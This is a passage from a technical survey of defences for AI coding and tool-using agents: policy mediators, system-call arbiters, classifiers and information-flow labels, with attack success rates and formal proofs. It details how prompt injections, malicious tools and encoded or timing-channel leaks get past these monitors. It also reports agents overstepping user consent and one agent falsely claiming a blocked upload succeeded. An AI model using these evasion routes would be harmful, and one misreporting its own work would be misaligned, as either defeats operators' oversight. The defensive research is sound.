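On the AgentDojo benchmark, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion of the policy in this test, to imitate a careless user. With only the first policy, 2.5% of attacks succeeded, so the user's request contained most of the useful information. This may not hold for open-ended work, since many AgentDojo requests state a clear goal. When a reviewer checked the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded, but Shi and colleagues assumed the reviewer would always refuse a malicious address.

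Progent's protection only slightly reduced task completion when there were no attacks, and increased it under attack. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) quotes the rates from Progent's revised evaluation. Without attacks, agents completed 76.3% of tasks with Progent and 79.4% without it. Under attack, they completed 61.3% with Progent and 54.0% without it, because the injected instructions no longer diverted the protected agents.

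*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantee depends on correct and complete policies, and that a malicious tool result might lead an update to relax them. The second objection seems to concern an earlier version, since the solver now sends any relaxation to the approver. The first objection still holds, because the solver compares the new policy with the old one and has no information about what the task needs. If the initial policy is too permissive, every later check can pass while the agent does harm.

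For AI-generated code, Progent works best when the program acts through host functions. For example, a rule for `query_orders` could restrict queries to a single quarter. If the tool is a shell that accepts any command, a rule can match only the command's text, as OpenCode's checks do.

### A model that judges system calls

Joos and Pradel designed AgentBouncer for coding agents that run arbitrary commands. A language model, called the arbiter, makes the difficult decisions while the program is running. The kernel holds each relevant system call until AgentBouncer responds. AgentBouncer reduces the call to the operation, the file or other resource, and, for files, whether the program is trying to read or write. A proxy converts web requests to the same form, including the full address and the contents.

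Even a simple command can make hundreds of system calls, so AgentBouncer tries to decide without the arbiter. It first looks in a cache for an earlier decision on the same request. Then it checks a preset profile of 60 permissions that nearly every task needs, such as running system programs and reading shared libraries. Finally, it checks whether the arbiter has already approved a whole folder that contains the resource. For instance, when a test run writes one temporary file, the arbiter can approve the test's temporary folder for the rest of the task.

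The arbiter receives the remaining requests. For each request, it reads the user's task, the current tool call, the agent's stated reason for the call and the request itself, then judges whether the request is necessary and whether it is safe.

| | Clearly necessary | Necessity unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly safe | Allow | Allow |
| Safety uncertain | Allow if probably safe | Deny unless nearly certain of safety |
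| Unsafe | Deny | Deny |

The table simplifies a sliding scale. The less necessary a request seems, the surer the arbiter must be that it is safe. Necessity alone would be a poor test, because programmers often try things whose use becomes clear only later. For example, an agent may not need to write a scratch file to a temporary folder, but the file does no harm.

In an average task without an attack, AgentBouncer made 28,167 decisions. The profile settled 96.69% of them and the caches another 3.28%, which left about 8 for the arbiter. Joos and Pradel estimate that without these shortcuts, the arbiter would cost about $13 and take 25.5 hours per task.

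### The validation tool that deletes a file

One of Joos and Pradel's test attacks uses a tool called `validate_patch`, which is supposed to check that a patch (a file of code changes) is well-formed. It does, but it also tries to delete `/etc/gshadow`, a system file that holds group passwords in scrambled form.

1. The agent has fixed a bug and calls the tool. AgentBouncer notes the tool's description and the agent's reason for using it.
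2. The tool opens `/dev/null`, a standard place to discard output. The profile permits this.
3. The tool asks to delete `/etc/gshadow`. Neither the profile nor the caches cover this request, so the arbiter receives it.
4. The arbiter finds that the deletion is harmful and has nothing to do with validating a patch. The system call fails with a permission error, and the file stays.
5. AgentBouncer adds a note about the denial to the tool's output, and the agent completes its task.

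AgentSentinel, an earlier defence that monitors events while a tool runs, also classified the deletion as malicious. But it checks events after they happen, so it killed the process only once the file was gone. In Joos and Pradel's tests, 24 attacks took full effect even though AgentSentinel killed the process, and 37 more took partial effect. An attacker who knew about the delay could split an attack into steps that each need only one system call.

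When the monitor is wrong, killing the process also does more damage than denying a single system call, because the whole command fails. A command often still works after a denied call. For example, `ls`, which lists files, opens `/etc/passwd` to look up the owners' names. When the arbiter refused this, `ls` continued and printed the owners' numeric IDs instead. In runs without attacks, AgentBouncer wrongly denied something in 3.42% of tool calls, but only 0.25% of tool calls failed as a result.

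AgentBouncer could still check a different value from the one the kernel uses. Its arbiter takes 3.3 seconds on average to answer, and permitted calls then proceed as usual. If the kernel rereads the path from the program's memory at that point, a second thread will have had far longer to change the path than in Janus.

### Results on 340 attacks

Joos and Pradel adapted 85 harmful goals from RedCode-Exec and paired each with a real bug from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. They delivered each goal in four ways: an instruction injected into the task description, a malicious tool, a script planted on the machine with an instruction to run it, and a repository whose tests trigger the attack. This produced 340 attacks. GPT-5.6 Luna served as both agent and arbiter.

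AgentBouncer reduced the attack success rate from 99.41% without supervision to 10.59%. With AgentBouncer, the rate was 15.29% for planted scripts, 12.94% for injected instructions and 7.06% for each of the other two routes.

The comparison includes several defences besides AgentSpec and AgentSentinel. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, checked either the first prompt or each tool call. Drift has one model plan the task and another check that each tool call fits the plan.

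| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved without attack | Harmless tool calls that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.41% | 71.47% | |
| Llama Guard on the prompt | 84.12% | 75.29% | |
| Drift | 83.53% | 67.06% | 1.04% |
| AgentSentinel | 33.82% | 76.47% | 2.48% |
| AgentSpec | 28.82% | 63.53% | 25.87% |
| Llama Guard on tool calls | 11.47% | 1.18% | 71.57% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.59% | 72.94% | 0.25% |
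| AgentBouncer's profile without the arbiter | 0.00% | 8.24% | 13.91% |

There were 85 tasks without attacks, so differences of a few points in the third column may be due to chance. AgentBouncer added 47 seconds and $0.0036 to the average task, which took about a minute without it. The added time is a long wait for someone watching the screen but hardly matters for overnight work.

Most of the 36 successful attacks took a step that looked harmless by itself, such as reading a possibly sensitive file. Five of the 20 attempts to put malicious code in `.bashrc` succeeded because the arbiter doesn't receive the content a program writes to a file. In two cases, a cached permission was too broad. The arbiter had let a harmless command read a file about the computer's processors and had extended that permission to the entire `/sys` folder, which also contained the attack's target. An attacker can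 also overwrite a script after the arbiter has allowed it to run. The new script then runs under the cached approval, though it needs a new decision for any new file or address it accesses.

Joos and Pradel tested one agent, using attacks from an existing collection that nobody had tuned against the arbiter. Attack success was 7.65% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in both roles, so the result doesn't depend on a single model.

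### Guarantees and success rates

Anderson wanted a mechanism small enough for people to analyse completely. Nobody can do that with an arbiter made of model weights, and Joos and Pradel say that AgentBouncer provides "no formal security guarantees". It stops only a proportion of attacks, which is weak protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 10.59% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about two in three.

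Real attempts aren't independent, which makes the average even less informative. In 11 of the 17 categories of attack, no attempt succeeded by any route. Repeating an attack from one of those categories may achieve nothing, but an attacker who has learned what the arbiter misses can succeed much more often than one time in ten.

In the last row of the table, AgentBouncer refused everything outside its profile. This stopped every attack, but it also stopped almost all the work, because the agent couldn't save changes to the repository. Most operators would write a less strict policy. The comparison doesn't include a fixed policy that also allows writes inside the project folder, which would let the agent edit code. Under that policy, the agent would probably solve many more tasks, and some attacks on the repository itself would probably get through. The arbiter's advantage over a good fixed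 policy is therefore unknown.

An operator can combine the two by always forbidding some requests, always allowing others, and leaving the rest to the arbiter. The arbiter then can't mistakenly approve a forbidden request. AgentBouncer supports this, because a prohibition in the profile overrides a permission and the arbiter never receives the request. Joos and Pradel included no prohibitions in their tests, to avoid tailoring the profile to known attacks. A company installing the system doesn't have that concern and could forbid access to private keys and password files from the start.

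Progent has a similar layer of fixed rules, which it applies before the rules for the task. A call that the fixed rules don't mention passes to the task's policy, so only explicit prohibitions are binding, although Shi and colleagues present the fixed rules as a bound on everything the agent can do. To set a complete bound, an operator has to write prohibitions that cover everything outside it, such as a ban on posts to any address except the reports service, or put the agent in a sandbox that lacks the forbidden files and connections.

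This makes part of the policy certain, but serious harm can still occur in the rest. For example, Singh and Srinivasa found that when a mediator checked only a request's destination, the request could carry a secret to an approved service. Reversible effects are the safest to leave to a learned judge, because version control or a shadow copy can repair its mistakes.

### What the judge reads

Claude Code's auto mode is a widely used learned judge. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a preview in March. Fixed rules allow file reads and edits inside the project, and a classifier decides whether to allow most other actions. The classifier checks tool calls, so, like Progent, it does not directly monitor what a tool does after it starts.

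Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Injected instructions usually arrive in tool results, and an agent's explanation might sway the classifier toward a bad decision. On a test set of real cases in which Claude had overstepped, the classifier did worse when it could also read the explanations and tool results.

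AgentBouncer also withholds tool results from its arbiter, but it includes the agent's explanation, which Joos and Pradel consider important for understanding why a tool is running. Both choices are reasonable, because a shell command often shows its purpose, while a request to open one file may mean little without an explanation. However, including the explanation means that an injected instruction can reach AgentBouncer's arbiter through the agent's own words.

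Auto mode also shows that reducing a judge's false alarms can make it miss more real overstepping. A fast first check wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. A slower second check, which reviews only what the first one flags, cut this to 0.4%. But the share of real overstepping that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. That share is imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. For instance, when a user said "clean up the PR", the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

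### Approval by people

Most of these systems send some decisions to a person. AgentSpec can prompt the user whenever a rule matches, and Progent can do so for each expansion. Auto mode returns to manual approval after blocking three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

People who are asked to approve many commands stop reading the requests. The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic's testers, who stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands and did worse as sessions went on. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that it allowed. Anthropic sells the product and ran the comparison in an artificial setting, but the gap is too wide for the setting to explain all of it.

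Data from ordinary use support the same conclusion, though less firmly. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different kinds of work.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Many of those plan rejections probably concern quality rather than security, but they still show that users read the plans. The low rejection rate for commands is weaker evidence that users read those.

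Progent's expansions are closer to plans than to commands. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates needed approval, and each of those would have given the agent a new power, such as sending email. A person who gets one such request during a task has a better chance of noticing when it makes no sense. Shi and colleagues haven't tested this with real users, and they list users approving the wrong expansion as a limitation. For important changes to production systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions.

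## Can mediation stop data leaving through a permitted call?

The sales policy permits posts to the reports service, so a mediator that checks only the destination approves step (d) whatever the body contains. Besides the regional totals, the body might include customers' names, or a password from a settings file if the model has read an injected comment. Anyone with access to the reports service can then read this data. Rules on arguments, such as Progent's, can fix the recipient, but they can't determine whether a column of numbers came from the orders or from the payroll.

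### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy named this kind of failure the "confused deputy" in 1988, using the example of a compiler. The compiler could write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there, and users could tell it where to save debugging output. One user gave the name of a billing file in the system folder, and the compiler overwrote the file. The user had no right to change it, but the operating system checked only the rights of the compiler, which was acting as the user's deputy.

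A host mediator is in a similar position when it sends requests for a program that has no network access, because it uses its own access to send a body the program supplied. Capabilities would have prevented the compiler's mistake, because the user would have had to pass an open handle to the output file instead of a name, and could not have obtained a handle to the billing file. They help less with the sales program, which may need both the customer list and a handle to the reports service. It could send the contents of the list to the service, and neither handle would prevent this.

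### Uploads that carried a secret

Singh and Srinivasa gave a coding agent small tasks in a code repository, some of which required it to send a status report to an approved service. The agent used one open-weight model, Gemma 4, on a local computer. Each workspace contained a fake secret that the agent was allowed to read, since real tasks often require reading settings. In the attack tasks, a README, script or other file contained instructions to do something harmful, such as adding the secret to the report.

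A run counted as harmful if the secret reached either of two test servers, if the agent contacted the unapproved server, or if a protected file changed. Singh and Srinivasa checked the files themselves and the bytes the servers received, because a log can record a block even when the data has left by another path. They ran each task twice in each of five configurations, which gave 110 runs for the first set of 11 tasks and 300 for the second set of 30.

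| Configuration | Harmful attack runs, first set | Harmless tasks completed, first set | Harmful attack runs, second set | Harmless tasks completed, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard that checks each proposed call | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox with no network | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Guard and sandbox, with a host mediator for approved posts | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
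| The same, with text matching on the body | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

With the sandbox alone, no runs were harmful, but every legitimate upload failed. The mediator restored all the uploads by sending requests from the host, outside the sandbox. But the guard checked only each request's destination, so the mediator also delivered the secret in six attack runs.

In the last configuration, the mediator blocked any post that contained a complete line from a sensitive file. This check stopped both disclosures in the first set but missed two in the second, where the agent had sent only part of a line. In a separate group of 72 runs, it also missed encoded copies of the secret. Singh and Srinivasa's detector missed three encoded disclosures, which they found later by decoding what the servers had received. A program can write the same secret in any number of ways, so no list of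 known forms can be complete.

They also tried a rule that blocked all posts and shell commands once the agent had read a sensitive file. It prevented the disclosures, but it also blocked harmless posts and stopped the agent from encoding a public file.

An existing scanner called SafeAgents did no better on encoded secrets. Singh and Srinivasa combined it with a sandbox called OpenShell and again let the host send approved requests. In both runs of an attack with an encoded secret, the mediator delivered the entire settings file. SafeAgents can refer suspicious calls to a language model, but it approved these calls without doing so.

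The experiments used one model and hand-written attacks that did not adapt to the defences. Both text-matching failures in the second set came from the same task. Singh and Srinivasa calculate that no harmful runs out of 14 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 19%, and none out of 36 with up to about 8%. The study is therefore weak evidence that the sandbox is safe, but much stronger evidence that approving a destination is not enough, because a single delivered secret would show that.

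### Rules for the body of a request

A mediator can instead specify what the body of a permitted call may contain. In another 12 runs, Singh and Srinivasa allowed only four exact messages to one address. This rule blocked both attacks. It also blocked both harmless uploads, because the agent had typed a backslash and an "n" where the rule required an actual line break. After each of the four refusals, the agent claimed that it had published its report.

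Singh and Srinivasa then changed the rule to accept different line breaks and wrapping. In four new runs, both harmless uploads succeeded and both attacks failed. However, they wrote the new rule after seeing what had gone wrong, and it covers only one fixed public message. The runs show that a payload rule can work if it handles formatting, but they provide no evidence about reports whose contents vary.

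For the sales report, the mediator could require four known region names with a number beside each. This would block customers' names and most passwords, but a hostile program could still hide information in the numbers. By choosing the last three digits of each total, it could send about 40 bits, enough for two salaries. The operator could prevent this with a host function that calculates the totals and posts them itself, so that the generated program has no control over the body. But rules like these don't work for free text, such as a summary of customer complaints, because no simple parser can distinguish a permitted sentence from a confidential one.

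### Labels that follow values

An information-flow label records where a value came from or who may see it. Any value computed from a labelled value also gets the label, so the mediator doesn't have to recognise a secret in the finished report. Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics in 1976.

An interpreter is a good place to track labels because it carries out every operation in the program. It can label each variable separately, whereas a system-call monitor usually has to give the whole process a single label.

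The basic rules are

```
label(x + y) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)
send v to r only if label(v) ⊑ label(r)
```

The symbol ⊔ stands for the join, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both inputs. If the only labels are public and secret, their join is secret. The second rule blocks a send if the value's label is more restrictive than the recipient's.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also uses labels that list a value's permitted readers. The join of two such labels is the intersection of their lists, because anyone not allowed to read one of the inputs should not read the result. A send goes ahead only if everyone who can read the destination is on the value's list.

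Suppose the manager, the finance team and the sales staff can all read the reports service. All three may read order amounts, but only the manager and the finance team may read the discounts customers negotiated.

| Value | Permitted readers | Post to the reports service |
|---|---|---|
| `amount` | Manager, finance, sales | Allowed |
| `discount` | Manager, finance | Refused |
| `amount - discount` | Manager, finance | Refused |
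| `encode(discount)` | Manager, finance | Refused |

The last row is the case that text matching failed to catch. Encoding changes the discount's text, but the interpreter keeps the label on the encoded value because it computed that value from the discount.

### Why a branch needs a label

In all these examples, the secret value itself goes into the result, which is called an explicit flow. A program can also reveal a secret through a decision:

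```
flag = "no"
if discount > 1000:
    flag = "yes"
post(flag)
```

Both words are constants that anyone may read. If the interpreter labels a result by combining only the labels of the values that go into it, it treats `flag` as public and allows the post. The sales staff then learn whether the discount exceeds 1,000. Seventeen such yes-or-no answers are enough to find any whole number below 100,000.

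The remedy is a program-counter label, which is a label for the program's current position. When the interpreter enters the branch, it adds the label of `discount` to the program-counter label, and every value assigned inside the branch also gets that label. If the discount is 1,500, `flag` becomes "yes" with the discount's label, and the mediator refuses the post.

This still doesn't solve the whole problem. If the discount is 500, the interpreter skips the assignment, so `flag` keeps its public label and "no" goes out. The sales staff can infer that the discount is at most 1,000, because a larger one would have led to a refusal. Information leaks through the branch the program didn't take, even though the interpreter correctly labelled every line it executed.

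*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes an interpreter that stops a program when a branch that depends on a secret tries to change a less restricted part of the conversation with the model, so the program cannot continue with a misleading public label. Someone who can tell whether the program finished may still learn one bit per run. Garby and colleagues accept this leak, which most systems of this kind also allow. It becomes serious if other software keeps restarting stopped programs, because each attempt can reveal another bit.

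Another solution is to check both branches before running anything. In *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), a language model writes a complete plan in a small language, and SPA then works out all the labels from the plan's text. Both branches of a condition receive the condition's label. SPA would therefore reject a plan that posted "yes" or "no" to the sales staff from inside these branches, whatever the discount was. It applies the same rule to loops, whose number of repetitions can also reveal a secret. The plan language has no arithmetic, so step (b) would need a separate tool to add up the orders.

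### Labels for a language model's context

A language model makes labelling harder because its response can combine anything in its context. Costa and colleagues therefore label each response with the join of the labels on everything the model has read. These labels cover both who may read the data and its integrity, meaning whether it can be trusted. Anything computed from a mix of trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted, so once an injected comment enters the context, every later response is labelled untrusted.

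Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, developed at Microsoft, keeps restrictive data out of the model's context where it can.

1. A tool returns data with labels. If a value has a more restrictive label than the context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
2. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also ask a separate model, which has no tools, to summarise the contents. The summary goes into a new variable and inherits the labels.
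3. If the first model has to read the contents to decide what to do, FIDES adds them to its context. The context takes on their label, and the policy may then refuse later calls.

FIDES can require that the decision to make a call came from a trusted context, that all recipients are allowed to read the data, or both. With only the second condition, an injected comment could still trigger a post, but the post could contain only data that all its recipients are allowed to read.

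CaMeL, which Odersky and colleagues compared with TACIT, also separates planning from untrusted text. As Girrens and Wang describe it, one model writes executable code from the user's request, and a second model, which has no tools, interprets what the tools return. Each value carries a record of its source and permitted recipients, and each tool has its own policy for checking those records. CaMeL's developers call the records capabilities, although they work as labels. Separate policies for each tool can express rules that a simple ordering of labels can't, but the guarantee then depends on people writing every policy correctly.

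Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL misses some flows through branches that a program does not take. CaMeL also restarts refused programs from an outer loop that does not track labels. These gaps matter more if an attacker can influence the code than if the code just contains a mistake.

### Results on AgentDojo

Most evaluations of these designs use AgentDojo, but with different models and settings, so comparisons within a row of this table are more reliable than comparisons between rows.

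| Design and test | Attacks that succeeded with checks | Tasks completed with checks | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES with GPT-4o, average of four task areas | 0, against 152 with no defence | 50.0% | 84.3% with no defence |
| SPA on single requests | 0.0% | 29.0% | 53.0% with SPA's label checks off |
| SPA on a series of related requests | 0.2% | 35.3% | 62.5% with SPA's label checks off |
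| Garby and colleagues' agent, banking tasks only | 2 of 1,296 runs | About the same as CaMeL without its policy checks | CaMeL's completion rate halves with its checks on |

Published task-completion rates for CaMeL vary. Singh and Srinivasa cite 77% on AgentDojo with CaMeL and 84% without a defence. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives 67% for CaMeL, perhaps from an earlier version of the CaMeL evaluation.

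The finding of zero successful attacks against FIDES partly reflects how Costa and colleagues set up the test. They marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels covered every known entry point, whereas an operator won't have a list of the fields attackers will use. They also excluded three attacks that AgentDojo had counted as successful, judging after inspection that the policy allowed them or that no real attack had occurred. The result shows that the policy works when the labels are right, but it is weaker evidence that an operator will label data correctly.

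Policy checks cause only part of the loss in completed tasks. Even without them, FIDES completed fewer tasks than an ordinary agent, often because GPT-4o confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. A better model helps with these errors. With the checks on, OpenAI's o1 raised the completion rate on travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

The other cause is that many useful tasks depend on untrusted data. In an example from Girrens and Wang, an agent stores an invoice on Monday, and on Tuesday its user asks it to pay. If an attacker wrote the account number, the money goes to the attacker even when the agent follows the user's instructions exactly. SPA keeps the invoice's untrusted label overnight, so a payment tool that requires trusted input refuses the number. But honest suppliers' invoices also come from outside and receive the same label, so the tool refuses those too. A better model can't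 solve this, because somebody has to decide which suppliers to trust.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, an agent from a Microsoft team that uses labels to decide when to ask a person for approval. Prudentia builds on FIDES but tells the model about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without any approvals, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that requests approval before every consequential action.

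Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for untrusted data once. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can approve the email instead of ten separate actions. That would reduce the fatigue Anthropic found among its testers, but the one decision would matter more. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would approve legitimate requests and stop attacks, so their experiment didn't measure how well real users would do this.

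### Deliberate release and excessive labels

Sometimes an operator wants to share information derived from confidential data, for example by letting sales staff see regional totals but not individual orders. Under the basic rule, the totals have the same permitted readers as the orders, so the mediator blocks sales staff from seeing the totals. To allow it, someone must deliberately relax the label on the totals, which is called declassification.

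The safest place to do this is in a narrow host function that accepts order rows, checks that each group is large enough, and returns totals with a less restrictive label. The operator has to trust this function, because an error in it can release data the mediator would otherwise have stopped. Even a correct total may reveal an individual value when someone combines it with other totals, as in the salary example.

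FIDES can also relax a policy for answers that carry little information. If the isolated model may answer only yes or no, the policy can accept the answer even if it comes from an untrusted email, since it carries at most one bit. This is reasonable for a single question, but the answers to many questions can add up to the whole secret, as with the discount. Costa and colleagues did not use this feature in their AgentDojo tests.

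Kolluri and colleagues chose to ask about each call in Prudentia rather than allow general declassification, because whether to release private data depends on the situation. However, their policy allows a send without asking if the decision came from a trusted context, even when the recipients are not on the data's list of readers. This stops prompt injection, but a model that misunderstands an honest request can still send the customer list to the reports service, and the policy will allow it as if the user had made the decision.

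Labels can also become too restrictive to be useful when the system combines so many that every value appears to depend on everything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion. Labeling each column separately helps, because the sales totals then don't inherit restrictions from a customer-name column that the program never used. The paper also suggests estimating how much information each output carries about each input. This could allow more harmless work, but a wrong estimate could let a secret through.

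*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compared FIDES with a newer tracker called NeuroTaint. FIDES missed 23 of 40 cases in which data had influenced an action through a decision, and it wrongly flagged 94 of 140 cases in which the data had no influence. NeuroTaint missed 3 of the 40 and wrongly flagged 1 of the 140. NeuroTaint's developers ran the comparison, which may favour their system. FIDES's misses are still plausible, because its guarantees cover only explicit flows. Costa and colleagues chose that limit because full protection against flows through decisions would block too many useful calls.

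### Timing and other covert channels

A program can also pass on information through its timing, the number of requests it makes, or whether it finishes. Butler Lampson described the problem in 1973, in a paper on confining programs that handle other people's private data. He called a channel covert if nobody intended it to carry information, such as a program's effect on the load of a shared computer, which another program could measure.

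Suppose the sales program can choose the second at which it posts its report during a one-hour period. The choice among 3,600 moments can carry

```
log2(3600) ≈ 11.8 bits
```

Two reports can therefore carry more than 23 bits, even if their bodies contain only correct public totals. That is enough to encode a whole-number salary below 200,000, which needs fewer than 18 bits. The risk comes from a hostile library or model and someone who can observe the timing, not from ordinary mistakes.

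Recent label-based designs mostly leave these channels out of their guarantees. Costa and colleagues exclude timing and network packet length, and *APPA* (2026), which presents another label-based system for agents, excludes covert timing channels. Girrens and Wang exclude side channels below their trusted base, such as those in hardware.

Tallam and Miller propose limiting repeated calls, merging many small requests into one, and making operations take the same time whatever the data. They don't report testing these measures. For the sales report, the mediator could hold each upload until the next full hour. The program could then choose only whether to post in a given hour, which would reduce the channel from 11.8 bits to one bit per hour. The manager might wait up to an hour for the report. That delay is acceptable for quarterly figures but not for a coding agent that makes several requests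 a minute.

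## What can be proved about a mediator that does not trust the code?

Tests show only how a mediator handles the programs someone thought to try, and an AI-generated program may do something those programs didn't. A proof can cover every possible program, but only for policies that a mediator can enforce, and it applies to the running system only if its assumptions hold there.

### Policies a monitor can enforce by halting a program

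Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examines monitors that follow one run of a program and halt it when its next step would break a security policy. Most firewalls and operating-system checks work this way. Such a monitor has a record of the program's steps so far, but no information about later steps or what the program would have done with other data.

Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a policy whose every violation happens at a definite point, after which nothing can put it right:

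```
If a run breaks the policy, then for some n,
every run with the same first n steps breaks it too.
```

One enforceable policy forbids a program from sending a message after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states. It starts in "no file read", where it allows everything, and moves to "file read" at the first read. From then on it allows everything except sending.

A rule might require that a confirmation eventually follow every payment. A program that has paid and not confirmed may still confirm at its next step, so no finite run permanently breaks the rule. The monitor can halt the program before it pays, which also stops programs that would have confirmed, or it can allow the payment, but then it cannot make the confirmation happen.

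A monitor cannot enforce a ban on leaks exactly, for a different reason. In the discount example, posting "no" leaks information only because the program would have posted "yes" for a larger discount, and the monitor cannot check this because it follows only one run. Schneider notes that monitors meant to stop information flow enforce a stricter policy, so they also refuse some harmless runs. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) applies the same limit to guardrails for AI agents.

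A monitor also cannot enforce some deadlines, even though a program misses a deadline at a definite point. If the manager must have the report within ten minutes, the monitor can halt the program, but the ten minutes will still run out. The monitor can enforce a limit on the number of program steps, because a halted program takes no more steps, though the manager still gets no report.

### Monitors that hold back or add actions

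Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied a stronger kind of monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress a program's actions and insert actions of its own. For the payment rule, it accepts the payment from the program but holds it until the program confirms, then releases both the payment and the confirmation. If the program does not confirm, the monitor sends no money.

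Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce a class of policies called renewal properties, if doing nothing is valid and a computer can decide whether any finite run is valid. In a renewal property, an endless run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings are valid. The payment rule is a renewal property because a valid run keeps returning to points where every payment so far has its confirmation. So is any policy made of transactions. Cordon's queue of outgoing messages and a broker's uncommitted database changes are practical examples.

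A monitor can hold an action back only if the program can continue without the action's real result. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the program to receive the reply, and then decide whether to send the email.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies gates that must decide whether to allow an agent's action before it takes effect and can't buffer it. Such a gate can enforce only safety properties. It can't enforce the payment rule, because it can't recall a payment, and refusing all payments would disrupt agents that do confirm. It can enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient by keeping one counter per recipient and day.

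These results assume that the gate can determine the relevant facts exactly. Whether an email contains personal data is a matter of judgement, and a model that judges it will make mistakes. Ray shows that the information available and the rate of missed violations together set a minimum rate of wrongly blocked actions, which no choice of threshold or combination of judges can reduce. These rates can also change once blocking alters what the agent tries next, and a guarantee measured on ordinary requests doesn't carry over to an attacker who rewrites the text that the judge reads. AgentBouncer's attack success rate was measured on certain attacks and is therefore not proved to hold for others.

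### A proof for every action a model can return

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove that a policy holds for the mediator inside an agent framework, the software that turns a model's answers into operations. They assume nothing about the model's behavior except that it returns a value of type `Action`, which lists the operations the framework offers. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, they declare the model as a procedure without a body, so the checker must account for every value the procedure could return.

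The proof compares two descriptions of the mediator. M is a short, abstract version that is easy to reason about, and I is a detailed version close to the running code. Each answers an action with an event, such as a file read, and moves to a new state. If the mediator refuses an action, the event is "nothing happened". The theorem has four conditions:

```
(A1) Whatever actions arrive, every step of M obeys M's policy.
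(R1) M and I start in matching states.
(R2) If M and I are in matching states and I answers action a
     with event e, then M can answer a with an event that matches e,
     and both end in matching states again.
(R3) Whenever a step of M obeys M's policy, the matching step of I
     obeys I's policy.
```

Then every step of I obeys I's policy, whatever actions arrive.
```

R1 to R3 together mean that I refines M. The proof is an induction on the number of steps.

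1. By R1, the two versions match before the first step.
2. Suppose that they match before step n. The model returns some action, and I answers it. By R2, M has a matching answer to the same action, and the versions still match before step n + 1.
3. Repeating this builds a complete run of M with exactly the actions that the model chose. By A1, every step of that run obeys M's policy.
4. By R3, every step of I obeys its policy too.

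The induction does not depend on how the model chose its actions, so the result holds whether the model is confused, hijacked or hostile.

### Three actions and one folder

Suppose an agent has the actions `Read(path)`, `Write(path, text)` and `Delete(path)`, and the policy confines all three to the folder `/reports`. For simplicity, the file system has no symbolic links.

M needs only one state. If a path leads to a place inside `/reports`, M emits the operation on that place. Otherwise it emits nothing. A1 holds because M has no other way to emit an event.

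I keeps the folder's name in a variable called `root`. For each action, it resolves any `..` ("go up one folder") in the path, compares the result with `root`, and then performs or refuses the action. M's single state matches every state of I in which `root` is `/reports`.

| Action from the model | Where the path leads | Event in both versions |
|---|---|---|
| `Write("/reports/report.csv", totals)` | `/reports/report.csv` | A write to that file |
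| `Delete("/payroll/june.csv")` | `/payroll/june.csv` | Nothing |
| `Read("/reports/../payroll/june.csv")` | `/payroll/june.csv` | Nothing |

R1 holds if I sets `root` to `/reports` at the start. The proof of R2 has six cases, because each kind of action can have a path inside or outside the folder. In each case, we must show that the events match and `root` stays the same. These six cases cover infinitely many paths and texts. R3 holds because matching events concern the same place.

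An implementation that only checked whether the path starts with `/reports/` would fail R2, because the last action in the table would read the payroll file while M emitted nothing. A less obvious way to fail R2 would be to load `root` from a settings file inside `/reports` before each action. The model could then write a new folder name into that file, and I's state would no longer match M's. Dafny would reject the proof in both cases.

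The theorem doesn't stop the model from deleting every report in the folder, because the policy allows that.

### The proof for PocketFlow

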